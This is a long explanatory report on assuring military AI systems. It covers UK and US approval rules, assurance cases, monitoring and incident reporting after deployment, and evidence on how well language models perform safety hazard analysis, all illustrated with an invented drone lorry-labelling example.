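### The British chain

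Britain's rules for AI in defence are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). This is the first part of the directive, and the second part contains the five-question primer. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026. The ministry's existing safety and risk procedures also apply.

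A project team assesses ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a material change alters the overall risk. It combines impact and likelihood into a rating, which determines who must approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees for joint requirements and investment |
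| Moderate or minor | The leadership of the ministry's division concerned, which may delegate the decision |

The rating depends on the residual risk, which the directive describes as the severity if safeguards are in place and "working as intended". The lorry software might be rated major without its operators and moderate with them. If the team assumed that operators catch 90% of errors but the operators catch only half, the wrong level of the ministry may have approved the project. A team could guard against this by rating the project twice, once with the assumed figure and once with the lowest figure its tests support, and seeking approval from the higher of the two levels that the ratings require.

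The senior responsible owner of any medium- or high-risk AI project must tell the division's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) about it. The RAISO must ensure that all the division's AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. Larger or ethically riskier projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. Each year the division's executive board sends the second permanent under secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, which must be supported by auditable evidence. The statement covers the whole division, so it can't replace a decision about a particular system.

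The directive is less clear about who owns a risk. It requires "risk owners" to judge whether the evidence is adequate, but also makes the receiving RAISO accept the risk, without specifying whether these are the same person. The ministry argues that its organisations differ too much for it to prescribe every role. The rating scales are also inconsistent, because senior responsible owners must report "medium or high" risks, but the approval table's five ratings, from minor to critical, include neither term. A project can settle who owns a risk by recording one person's name, and should do so before an urgent decision is needed.

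The British directive gives operators a larger role in the work before approval than in the approval itself. Teams must involve users in developing and testing a system, including after software updates and retraining. They must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, partly to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects. Defence organisations must create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems and take part in the ethical risk assessment. These duties to involve operators are stronger than those in the US standard's acceptance rules, but the directive has no equivalent of the user representative's formal agreement, so a project can be approved even if operators who took part in every test object to the results.

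### An assurance case for the lorry software

A risk owner who has never used the software needs a way to judge the evidence for it. An assurance case does this by stating a claim, dividing it into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. For the lorry software, the main claim might be that in winter, when no snow is falling, no more than 1.5 wrong labels per 100 civilian lorries get past the operators.

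Suppose the developer runs the software on thousands of new images and it mislabels 4% of civilian lorries. Twenty operators then see five of these errors each and catch 75 of the 100. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, those 100 observations provide as much information as about 71 independent ones, so the true catch rate is probably between 65% and 85%. If it is 65%, operators miss 35% of the errors, and 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 wrong labels per 100 lorries get through. That is just within the claim, but only if the other parts of the case hold.

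| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software mislabels about 4% of civilian lorries | A test on images the developer had never seen | All the images come from one valley |
| Operators catch at least 65% of the errors | The trial with 20 operators | The trial took place in the morning, but the army will use the system at night |
| Operators stop using the software when snow starts to fall | Logs from a field exercise | It didn't snow during the exercise |

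Operators can help most with the third column, because they know whether anyone really switches a system off as soon as it starts to snow. The main claim also covers only the labels. To accept the risk of a wrongful attack, the owner needs a further claim about the second source, with evidence that this source doesn't depend on the same video.

The amount of evidence should match the consequences of failure. Under the British directive, teams must demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that suits the risk. The ministry expects that in some applications AI will be so hard to assure that the risk is too high, and it must not adopt AI there. A risk owner can therefore refuse a system because the evidence is weak, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

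### Is it safer to refuse the risk?

Refusing a defensive system can also lead to deaths. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem from the perspective of engineers who have worked on the safety of automated cars. In civilian engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. Under the US military standard, an authority accepts whatever risk remains. Civilian rules also treat less harm as better, whereas a missile must harm its target to be useful.

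Braun and colleagues distinguish three risks. The first is unintended harm from the system, such as debris that falls on a street after an air defence missile hits its target. Engineers should reduce this as they would in a civilian product. The second is intended harm to the attacker, which military decisions and the laws of war govern. The third is harm from the attack itself, which will be greater if nobody deploys the defence. Whoever decides whether to deploy the system should compare all three with what would happen without it.

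The paper is conceptual and contains no figures, but a simple formula shows how such a comparison could work. It covers harm to the people under attack and leaves out intended harm to the attacker:

expected deaths a year without the system = aH

expected deaths a year with it = a[(1 − q)H + qD] + M

Here a is the number of attacks a year, H is the number of deaths when an attack gets through, q is the share of attacks the system stops, D is the number of deaths from debris each time it stops one, and M is the number of deaths a year from accidents such as an unintended launch. Suppose H is 20, q is 0.8, D is 1 and M is 0.02.

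| Attacks a year | Deaths without the system | Deaths with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (a secure peace) | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 (a moderate threat) | 0.200 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 without the system, 0.05 with it | 0.200 | 0.260 |

In a secure peace, the system's accidents outweigh the protection it provides. Under a moderate threat, it cuts expected deaths by about two-thirds. In the last row, the launcher attracts attacks and the system does more harm than good. Braun and colleagues list both this possibility and effects on escalation, and acknowledge that risks from external threats are extremely hard to calculate. Development can also take decades, so a system designed in peacetime may enter service during a war, when the public will tolerate much more risk.

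It is right to include the risk of inaction, because a refusal that ignores it isn't neutral. But supporters of a system can then easily justify almost anything, since a high enough value of *a* will outweigh any number of accidents. Someone who wants the system should therefore not be the one who estimates the threat. The risk owner should see the unintended harm as a separate figure, with its own upper limit, before anyone subtracts the lives the system may save.

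A similar problem affects comparisons with existing methods. The British directive lets teams argue that the specific risk from an AI system is no greater than that of the human decisions it replaces. A risk owner needs to know the total number of errors as well as the error rate, because the total can rise even when the rate falls. Suppose analysts without the software pass on two wrong labels per 100 civilian lorries, and the team with the software passes on one. The software halves the risk for each lorry, but if it also lets the army check 10,000 lorries a month instead of 1,000, the number of wrong labels rises from 20 to 100 a month.

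### Who bears the risk without a voice?

Braun and colleagues point out that the people who accept a military risk are often not the people it endangers. Operators at least belong to an organisation that has a say, but other units may not. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery killed the crew of a British Tornado. The crew were not Patriot users, so a representative of those users would not have spoken for them.

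The US standard represents the people exposed to the risk better in tests than in service. During a test, the user representative is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. When a system enters service, it is the command the department has designated to represent the system's users. Pilots who fly over an air defence battery could therefore be represented during a test but not in a war. The department could fix this by also requiring agreement from the commands whose people will be within the system's reach, including allied commands where possible.

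Civilians have even less influence, because neither the US nor Britain requires anyone to agree to a risk on their behalf. Change 1 made the US standard cover harm to civilians, following a Pentagon plan that called for system safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. The edits that Hales lists don't mention that ability, which the drone in the European Defence Agency's scenario loses when its signal fails. British teams must assess a system's effects on civilians, and even on the targets of military action.

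Braun and colleagues suggest being partly open with the public about how a system's risks balance, since full disclosure could help an enemy. They also argue that their way of balancing risks doesn't shift risk unfairly between groups, because it weighs the benefit and the damage within the same scenario. But the debris may fall on people who were never in danger from the original attack. The argument is even weaker abroad, because the lorry drivers under the drone can't vote for the government that flies it, and the attacks the drone makes possible may not protect them.

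An army can't ask those drivers for consent, but it can appoint someone to represent their interests. A specialist in civilian harm, outside the project's chain of command, could review the assurance case and write an opinion that the risk owner must answer. Operators could do the same in a single page, written in their own words and not edited by their commander. The risk owner would still make the decision, but would have to sign it beneath the objections.

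## How is risk managed once a system is in use?

Once a system is in use, the army has to keep checking that the conditions under which the risk owner approved it still hold. Information from operators in the field has to reach the risk owner and lead to changes in the software, the training or the operating limits. British rules require most of this, but they rely on general safety schemes to collect reports of AI failures. Public documents don't clearly show that either Britain or the United States had a dedicated AI incident scheme working across its forces by autumn 2026.

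### From the field to the risk owner and back

Managing risk during use is a repeating cycle that starts with setting the system's operating limits. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, requires teams to define the context in which a system works acceptably and explain it to operators and risk owners. Teams must also restrict what the system does, for example by place, time or function.

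Engineers often express limits in terms that an operator can't check. "At least 40 pixels per vehicle" is precise, but someone watching a drone feed at two in the morning needs to know that the drone must stay below 900 metres at normal zoom. A usable card for the invented lorry software might have four lines:

- Don't use the labels while snow is falling.
- Stay below 900 metres.
- Get a second source for any label from a snowy scene.
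- Outside these limits, turn the labels off and identify vehicles by eye.

The last safeguard works only if crews can still do the job by eye. The directive therefore calls for training on difficult cases that force people to use older methods. The planners who receive the labels also need a warning, so anyone who uses AI to make a document or image must mark it as made with AI.

Before each mission, a commander decides whether to use the system. If snow is forecast from ten o'clock, the commander might allow the labels until half past nine. Commanders should be free to tighten the limits on the spot, but should need the risk owner's agreement to loosen them, because the risk owner accepted the risk only within those limits. The directive also requires monitoring during use, in case conditions drift outside the limits.

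Next, the unit records what happened. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) describes an imaginary command system that sends a reconnaissance team after each action, so that commanders can compare the expected outcome with the actual one. It also recommends that teams keep logs and records of key decisions throughout a system's life. For the lorry software, a useful entry would include the software version, the weather, the label, the operator's response and what the vehicle really was, if known.

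Checking outcomes in this way can miss one kind of error. An army usually looks again at vehicles it has attacked, so it may discover that a truck labelled military was a farm lorry. It has less reason to go back to vehicles the software labelled civilian, so it may never notice that some were military. To estimate both kinds of error, someone has to recheck a random sample of all the labels.

The March example of muddy vehicles shows how the rest of the loop might work. An operator overrules a "military" label on a muddy tractor and sends in a two-line report. A safety officer searches the logs and finds 14 similar cases. In three of them, other operators accepted the wrong label before a second source revealed the error. That evening the commander requires a second source for muddy vehicles, and trainers show every crew the 14 images. Retraining the software on muddy images will take two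 months, so the risk owner has to decide whether the temporary rule is enough until then. Finally, someone tells the operator what was done in response to the report.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026), the part of its general safety policy on accidents and incidents, sets out a similar sequence. An organisation should control the immediate problem, investigate the cause, look for the same weakness elsewhere, review its risk assessments and check that any new safeguard works. It should also assess new or changed hazards before it acts. For example, the rule about muddy vehicles might overload the only other drone crew in the area.

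If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires users to take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

### What should reopen an assessment?

*How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a page of the AI Knowledge Tree, gives three examples of material changes that require British teams to repeat their ethical risk assessment: a move from non-operational to operational use, an update that lets the system learn or significantly alters what it does, and a new environment with different legal or ethical implications. Each of these changes follows a decision, so someone can be told to start the reassessment when that decision is made. The army does not decide when the enemy changes its behaviour, so a person has to watch for that. This table applies the main triggers to the lorry case.

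| Trigger | Example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The developer retrains the software on muddy images | The test results, and the crew's sense of which labels to doubt |
| New equipment | The drone gets a different camera or processor | Results from the old equipment |
| New theatre | The unit moves from farmland to a port | The mix of vehicles, and so the share of alarms that are false |
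| New task | Planners start to use the labels for strikes, not just patrols | The severity of an error |
| Changed enemy behaviour | The enemy moves ammunition in milk lorries | The link between how a vehicle looks and what it is for |
| Pattern of near misses | The second source stops far more wrong labels than expected | The error rate that the risk owner accepted |

The last trigger needs a number, or people will argue about what counts as a pattern. At the accepted rate of one wrong label per 100 civilian lorries, a unit that watches 1,000 of them a month should see about ten wrong labels reach the second source. Assuming the errors are independent, chance alone would produce 18 or more in about 1.4% of months. The army could agree in advance to reopen the assessment if there are 18 or more in a month.

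*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, for not defining which "substantial" updates require a new validation or how often developers should re-evaluate a retrained model. A programme can set its own rules before the first update. For example, it might test every new version on the whole image library and hold a session with operators if more than one label in 100 changes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for US defence, would put such rules in an assurance plan and treats maintaining assurance as a separate phase that lasts throughout operations.

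### How a better model can make the team worse

An update can improve the software and still increase the risk, because what operators know about its errors comes from the old version. Before the update, the lorry software mislabelled four in every 100 civilian lorries, and operators caught three of those errors, so one got through. If the new version mislabels only two, but they are lorries for which operators have learned to trust the software's labels, and operators catch only 20% of the errors, then 1.6 errors per 100 lorries get through. Operators would have to catch at least half of the new errors to keep the risk from rising.

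JSP 936 covers both testing updated models and training their users, but its requirements are firmer on testing. Tests of an updated model must cover its old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose one skill while learning another (catastrophic forgetting). The directive describes training as critical for calibrating users' trust, but doesn't explicitly require a new session for every crew after every update. Even a short session could help a lot. For example, trainers could show crews ten images that only the old version got wrong and ten that only the new version gets wrong.

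### What does a 99% acceptance rate mean?

The directive requires teams to monitor an AI system's performance in use. The easiest figure to collect is how often operators accept its output, but on its own that is very weak evidence of how well the system performs. In this invented example, two crews each accept 99% of the labels they see.

| Per 1,000 labels | Accurate software, attentive crew | Weaker software, inattentive crew |
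|---|---|---|
| Labels the crew accepts | 990 | 990 |
| Wrong labels the software produces | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong labels the crew rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Correct labels the crew rejects | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong labels that get through | 2 | 42 |

The crews differed only in the labels they accepted. Both rejected eight wrong labels and two correct ones, so even a careful review of the rejected labels would not tell the crews apart.

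One solution is for an expert to recheck a random sample of accepted labels. In a sample of 200, the expert would find eight or nine errors on average from the second crew and usually none from the first. The check takes a few hours and doesn't disturb the operators, but it only works if the expert can establish what each vehicle really was.

The other solution is to insert known errors into simulator sessions. Suppose ten operators each work through several hundred labels that include five known errors, and together they catch 35 of the 50. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If one person's results resemble each other as much as in the earlier examples (a correlation of 0.1), the interval widens slightly, to about 54% to 82%. This is still narrow enough to distinguish the two crews, since the attentive crew, with its 80% catch rate, should find about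 40 of the 50 errors and the inattentive crew, with its 16% rate, about eight.

Fifty errors are too few to show small changes. If the same operators catch 30 of the 50 the following month, the drop from 70% to 60% could easily be chance. The army should look for a large drop, or combine several months of results, before concluding that a crew is losing concentration.

### Evidence from airport screening

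Airports have long used such inserted errors. A technique called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this lets screeners see threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

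People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. In an artificial screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. The same effect may help explain why operators check very accurate AI systems less carefully.

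The best evidence that inserted tests measure how well screeners find real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a test. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on the test images also found more of the real items. For a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were a little under 50% higher.

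However, the scores on test images overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, but their average on the test images approached and then passed 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average nears 90%. An army would also have to refresh its inserted errors, and should assume that operators who catch 70% of them in the simulator would probably catch fewer errors in service.

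Reliable individual scores also require many more tests than a military unit is likely to run. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. With about 100 images per screener, it reached 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 images in half a year. An operator who sees five inserted errors a month would need 20 months to reach even 100. An army can therefore use the results to assess its crews as a group, but it would be unfair to punish someone for catching only two errors out of five, although some airports do reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

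The airport method can't be copied in every respect. Its records contain no usable figures on false alarms, so they show how often people catch errors but not how often they reject something harmless. During a real mission, an inserted false "military" label could get someone killed if the software failed to withdraw it. Inserting errors in simulators and replayed recordings is safer, although people tend to be more alert there.

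Inserted errors may also measure attention better than they improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not increase detection beyond what double screening achieved. An army with one spare operator might prevent more errors by having that person check labels independently than by building a test programme, though it would then know less about how well each operator was performing.

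### Reporting without automatic punishment

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In the lorry case, it might be a wrong label that an operator misses but the second source stops. If the later checks miss one such label in 1,000, as assumed earlier, the army has about 999 near misses to learn from for every wrongful attack. But the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake.

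Britain's armed forces have a model for this from military aviation. The Nimrod Review of 2009, which followed the loss of an RAF aircraft and its crew over Afghanistan, recommended a culture of reporting and learning, and some parts of the ministry have adopted its approach. Under JSP 815, defence organisations must ensure that their people report every "safety occurrence", including near misses and unsafe conditions, through MySafety or an alternative system. The policy recommends, but does not require, an environment where people can report without fear of blame and leaders understand what someone did before they judge it.

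Under this kind of reporting, an investigator finds out what happened and why before anyone is penalised for an error they have admitted. Reporting doesn't give anyone immunity, and no safety scheme can excuse a war crime. An operator who misreads a label at the end of a double shift needs rest and perhaps a better display, but one who disables a warning to finish early may deserve punishment.

It is harder to show how many accidents such reporting prevents. JSP 815 gives reasons for reporting, such as finding trends and fixing hazards early, but these are not measured results. Air forces have also changed their aircraft, maintenance and training over the years, so a fall in accidents doesn't show how much reporting contributed. The number of reports is also ambiguous, because it can rise when a system gets worse or when people become more willing to report problems.

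An army can at least measure willingness to report problems with AI systems, because the software keeps a log. If the log contains 40 wrong labels that the second source stopped, and operators reported ten of them, the reporting rate is 25%. A rise to 60% the next year would be good news, even if the total number of reports went up.

### Which defence bodies collect AI incidents?

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the US Department of Defense was creating an "incident repository" for problems with AI. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, as part of the draft defence bill for 2027. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the proposal the first of its kind, which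 suggests that the repository had not become a full reporting programme. The proposal would protect people who disclose problems, but the alert describes other details as vague.

In Britain, JSP 936 requires monitoring but doesn't set up a separate scheme for AI incidents. *Principles into Practice*, another page of the AI Knowledge Tree, includes reporting incidents and malfunctions, and acting on those reports, in the monitoring stage of a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of its RAISOs, describes the most concrete arrangement, early examples of responsible AI officers at working level with clear routes to the RAISO above them. It compares these roles to safety and mishap programmes, and says the officers' tasks can include reporting AI incidents. The ministry also says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage". These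 officers could pass a report upwards, but that would not give the navy a common database in which to look up a fault the army had already found.

MySafety could already take many such reports, since a wrong label that nearly leads to an attack fits the definition of a near miss. But operators may not recognise it as one, because nothing crashed and nobody was hurt. *Report an AI incident*, a page from Defra, Britain's environment department, lists what counts as an incident, tells staff to report before they are sure, and promises no penalty for reports made in good faith. It mainly concerns data that staff may have shared with AI tools, but a targeting unit could write a similar page with its own examples to help operators recognise near misses.

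### Why reports go missing

Secrecy is the obstacle to sharing fault reports that is most specific to defence. There is a good reason for it, since a report that mud confuses the lorry-detection software would tell an enemy how to hide its lorries. But secrecy can also keep the report from people who could fix the fault. Under JSP 936, a model built with classified data must carry at least the same classification, so an engineer who could explain the error may not have clearance to examine the model. Units could write each report in two parts, one containing the place, mission and images, and the other only the software version, type of error and general conditions. The second part could go to more units, and perhaps to allies who use the same software, though even this part may need protection.

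Fear of blame is stronger when a mistake may have killed someone. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) commits the department to preserving individual accountability for decisions and outcomes that involve AI. The principle is sound, but an operator could take it as a reason to keep quiet about a wrong label. A force that stresses accountability should therefore explain in advance what happens to people who report their own mistakes. People may also be afraid to question the system itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* lists institutional pressure not to challenge flawed AI outputs among the dangers after deployment. JSP 815 includes anonymous reporting among the arrangements organisations may have.

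Suppliers may control the evidence needed to investigate errors. If a company holds the logs and the training images, the army can see that labels are wrong but not why. If the company can also change the model remotely, the army may not know which version made the error. JSP 936 requires the risk owner to be satisfied, before anyone reuses or retrains a model, that they have the relevant information about its known errors and limits. But it only advises that contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models, which is weaker than it needs to be. A poor contract could leave the risk owner unable to meet this requirement. *Laying the Groundwork* records a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms.

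For the lorry software, the contract should give the army a copy of every log from its own missions, notice before the model changes, and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. It should also let the army run its own images through the model, and it should set a deadline for the supplier to explain a reported error. The army has the most leverage to get these terms before it signs.

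The last obstacle is that nobody acts on a known problem, as happened after American exercises exposed identification friend or foe problems before the Patriot incidents. The scale that British defence organisations use to assess themselves under JSP 815 is surprisingly lenient. An organisation can earn "moderate", the second-highest of four ratings, for investigations whose improvements it doesn't carry out in good time. A stricter rule would require every report to have an owner and a deadline, and to stay open until a new test shows that the fix works. In the lorry case, that means testing the software and its operators again on the 14 muddy vehicles and some new ones.

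## Can AI tools do part of the risk assessment?

AI tools can suggest hazards that people have overlooked, sort large numbers of incident reports and flag unusual data from systems in use. They are much less reliable at judging how serious a risk is. There seems to be no published study comparing a language model with human analysts on the hazards of a defence system, so most of the evidence comes from cars, industrial processes, medical devices and civil aviation.

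### How well do language models find hazards?

In an early experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe commands in three versions of a water heater. They judged that 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. Errors appeared in 3 of 6 answers about the simplest heater and 29 of 44 about the most complex. Today's models are far more capable, but later studies have found a similar mixture of useful and incorrect answers.

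*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* tested four models on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people question every part of a process to find how it could depart from its design. UK Ministry of Defence guidance describes this as work for a team from several disciplines with substantial experience of the system. Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, but across the models only 19% to 37% of scenarios were valid. All four models still scored above 86% for similarity to a reference analysis, so similar wording is a poor guide to quality. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures, which the US military safety standard ranks among the least effective kinds.

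The largest comparison is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 real car hazard cases from certified safety engineers and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby varied. The models had to describe the hazard, identify who was at risk, and then rate the exposure, the severity and the controllability, which is how well people could avoid the harm. A car industry standard converts these three ratings into a safety level.

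Given a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for explaining how the malfunction would lead to the dangerous event was only 0.2, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that models generally describe hazardous events well. Another language model gave these scores, though Wu and colleagues compared a sample of 180 with engineers' ratings and found close agreement.

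The models did badly at rating risk. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The best score for controllability was even lower, at 0.216. In the invented lorry case, controllability corresponds to how often a tired operator will catch a wrong label, which an army should measure in trials.

The models made one dangerous error more often when asked to write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they gave the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, to 14.9% of the risks that engineers had placed in higher classes. With written reasoning, they did so for 41.0%. An assessor may nevertheless find a rating more convincing when it comes with an explanation.

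*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. It found that missed rare hazards, duplicate or generic entries, and weak safeguards were recurring problems. Twenty-six of the papers discussed ideas without fully implementing them. It also warns that models may have seen public test cases during training, which would inflate their results.

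Some results are more favourable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on real analyses, although the researchers were testing their own software. *Beyond Words* (2024) cites a specially trained model that outperformed six human experts in a preliminary security analysis, which looks for ways to attack a system. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest study to military equipment. It used a language model to analyse a portable water production system and had system experts review the results.

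### Why should people list the hazards first?

These results suggest using a language model to add to a list that people have already made. For the lorry software, operators and analysts would first write down hazards separately, combine their lists and save a dated copy. An analyst would then describe the system to the tool and ask for hazards without showing it the team's list, which may steer it towards the same ideas. Next, the analyst would show it the list and ask what is missing. People would accept or reject each proposal and record why, as in this invented example.

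| Tool's proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fog hides the markings on civilian lorries | Accept | Nobody had listed fog, so the army will add it to the trials |
| Long shadows at dawn look like gun barrels | Accept for testing | No operator has seen this, but the developer can check it on recorded images |
| Bad weather reduces accuracy | Reject | This repeats the entry on snow and is too vague to test |
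| The drone releases a weapon by accident | Reject | This drone is unarmed |
| Operators lose concentration, so remind them to stay alert | Accept the hazard, reject the safeguard | A reminder won't help a tired operator, but a shorter shift might |

The reason for accepting or rejecting an entry should concern the system. The team should not accept an entry just because the tool suggested it, or reject one just because they have never seen it happen, since operators are poor judges of rare events. Rejected proposals should stay in the log in case an incident proves the team wrong. People should also set the severity and probability themselves, because the models in the car study rated risk badly.

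The order matters because a ready-made list can limit what people look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers who see the tool's list first think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard that it omitted. Siddique's model of this effect can be simplified to two formulas for the share of hazards that people and the tool find together:

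people first: h + (1 − h)sm

tool first: m + (1 − m)kh

Here h is the share of hazards that people find working alone, and m the share that the tool finds working alone. In the people-first formula, s accounts for good proposals that people reject and for the tool's tendency to follow the people's list. In the tool-first formula, k is the share of their hazard-finding ability that people keep after reading the tool's list. Siddique uses illustrative values of 0.85 for h, 0.65 for m, 0.49 for s and 0.168 for k.

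Siddique gets 90% for people first and 68% for tool first. But the comparison is uneven, because only the tool-first calculation includes a 40% cut in the analysts' time, which lowers h to 0.51. Applying the same conditions to both orders gives a different picture:

| Analysts' time | People first | Tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 70% |
| Cut by 40% | 67% | 68% |

With these values, working first helps people a great deal, but the benefit disappears if managers use the tool as a reason to shorten the analysis. Nobody has measured the values in real safety work, and Siddique calls for controlled experiments. An army could run a small one by giving two similar teams the same system and changing only whether they do their own analysis before or after using the tool.

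It could also measure whether the tool is worth using. Suppose the tool makes 34 proposals and the team spends three minutes on each. If ten are valid and seven of those are already on the team's list, the army has found three new hazards in an hour and 42 minutes. That time is well spent if one of them is fog, but less so if all three are trivial.

### Can software find patterns in incident reports?

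Software can find related reports faster than people can, but it makes mistakes that are hard to notice. Aviation safety reports are mostly free text, and without such software people have to read them one by one, as *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) points out. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) goes beyond sorting reports and generates hazard scenarios from those submitted to a NASA scheme.

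*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured the precision and recall of software that sorts AI incidents by type of security weakness. Precision is the share of reports placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of reports belonging in a category that the software places there. Precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst, where about seven labels in eight were wrong. A chart of incident types made from those labels could look equally reliable in every category.

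Recall is harder to check than precision. Suppose an army has 2,000 incident reports, of which 40 concern wrong labels on muddy vehicles. The tool returns 50 reports, and 30 of them are relevant, so precision is 60% and recall is 75%. A safety officer can find the 20 irrelevant reports by reading all 50. But the ten relevant reports that the tool missed are among the other 1,950, and a random sample of 200 of those would contain only about one. It is quicker to check how many known cases the tool returns, such as the 14 muddy vehicles that the safety officer found in the logs.

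Software that extracts information about failures from logs and reports handles jargon and ambiguous wording poorly, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI in failure analysis. For example, if drone crews write "dirty tag" when mud causes a wrong label, a search for "misclassification" may miss their reports. Operators can supply a list of such terms in a few minutes.

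Reports may also be spread across separate systems. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, studied how the US armed forces record near misses and spoke to experts on several systems, including one for the whole Army, one for Navy cranes and one for faults in airdropped cargo. A tool that can search only one of them can't show that another service has had the same problem.

### Can AI warn that risk is rising?

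The US military already uses machine learning to forecast accidents. In January, the Air Force Safety Center (2026) released a tool that uses personnel data and more than a decade of safety records to forecast each squadron's risk and the factors behind it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Safety Tool Forecasts Mishap Risk* reports that new commanders can use it to see which of their squadrons are most at risk. The tool covers a unit's accidents in general, not failures of AI systems. Commanders should ask how often the squadrons it rates as high-risk later have more accidents than the others. They should also watch for crews who stop reporting mishaps to keep their forecast risk low.

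An alert for the lorry software would work faster. It could compare incoming images with those from the trials and warn the crew when snow, mud or a new camera makes them look different. It could also track how often operators overrule a label, although the army would still need to recheck labels at random to find the wrong ones that crews accept.

As in the Patriot example, false alarms can outnumber real ones when real problems are rare. Suppose 5 of 500 missions stray outside the operating limits. If the software detects 4 of them but also raises false alarms on 4% of the rest, or about 20 missions, only one alert in six is real. Crews may then start to ignore the alerts. The army could send weak alerts to a safety officer for weekly review and interrupt the crew only for strong ones.

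Someone also has to act on an alert. Under DSIAC's briefing, the command that receives an AI system would be responsible for monitoring it. For the lorry software, the command could decide in advance that, after a strong alert, it will turn the labels off until a person has looked at the images.

### What are the dangers of relying on these tools?

Over-reliance is the most obvious danger. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Assessors should be less prone to over-reliance if they do their own analysis before using the tool and have enough time for it. An army can also test its assessors by adding a false hazard to the tool's output and removing a real one, then checking whether they notice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes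 that a language model's output can be partly correct, which makes over-reliance harder to measure. Assessors should therefore judge the hazard, its cause and the proposed safeguard separately.

Supporters of these tools reply that people miss hazards too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a hazard goes undetected only if both the person and the AI miss it. If people find 80% of hazards, the tool finds 70% and their misses are independent, 6% go undetected (0.2 × 0.3). But if the tool finds just 20% of the hazards people miss, 16% go undetected (0.2 × 0.8).

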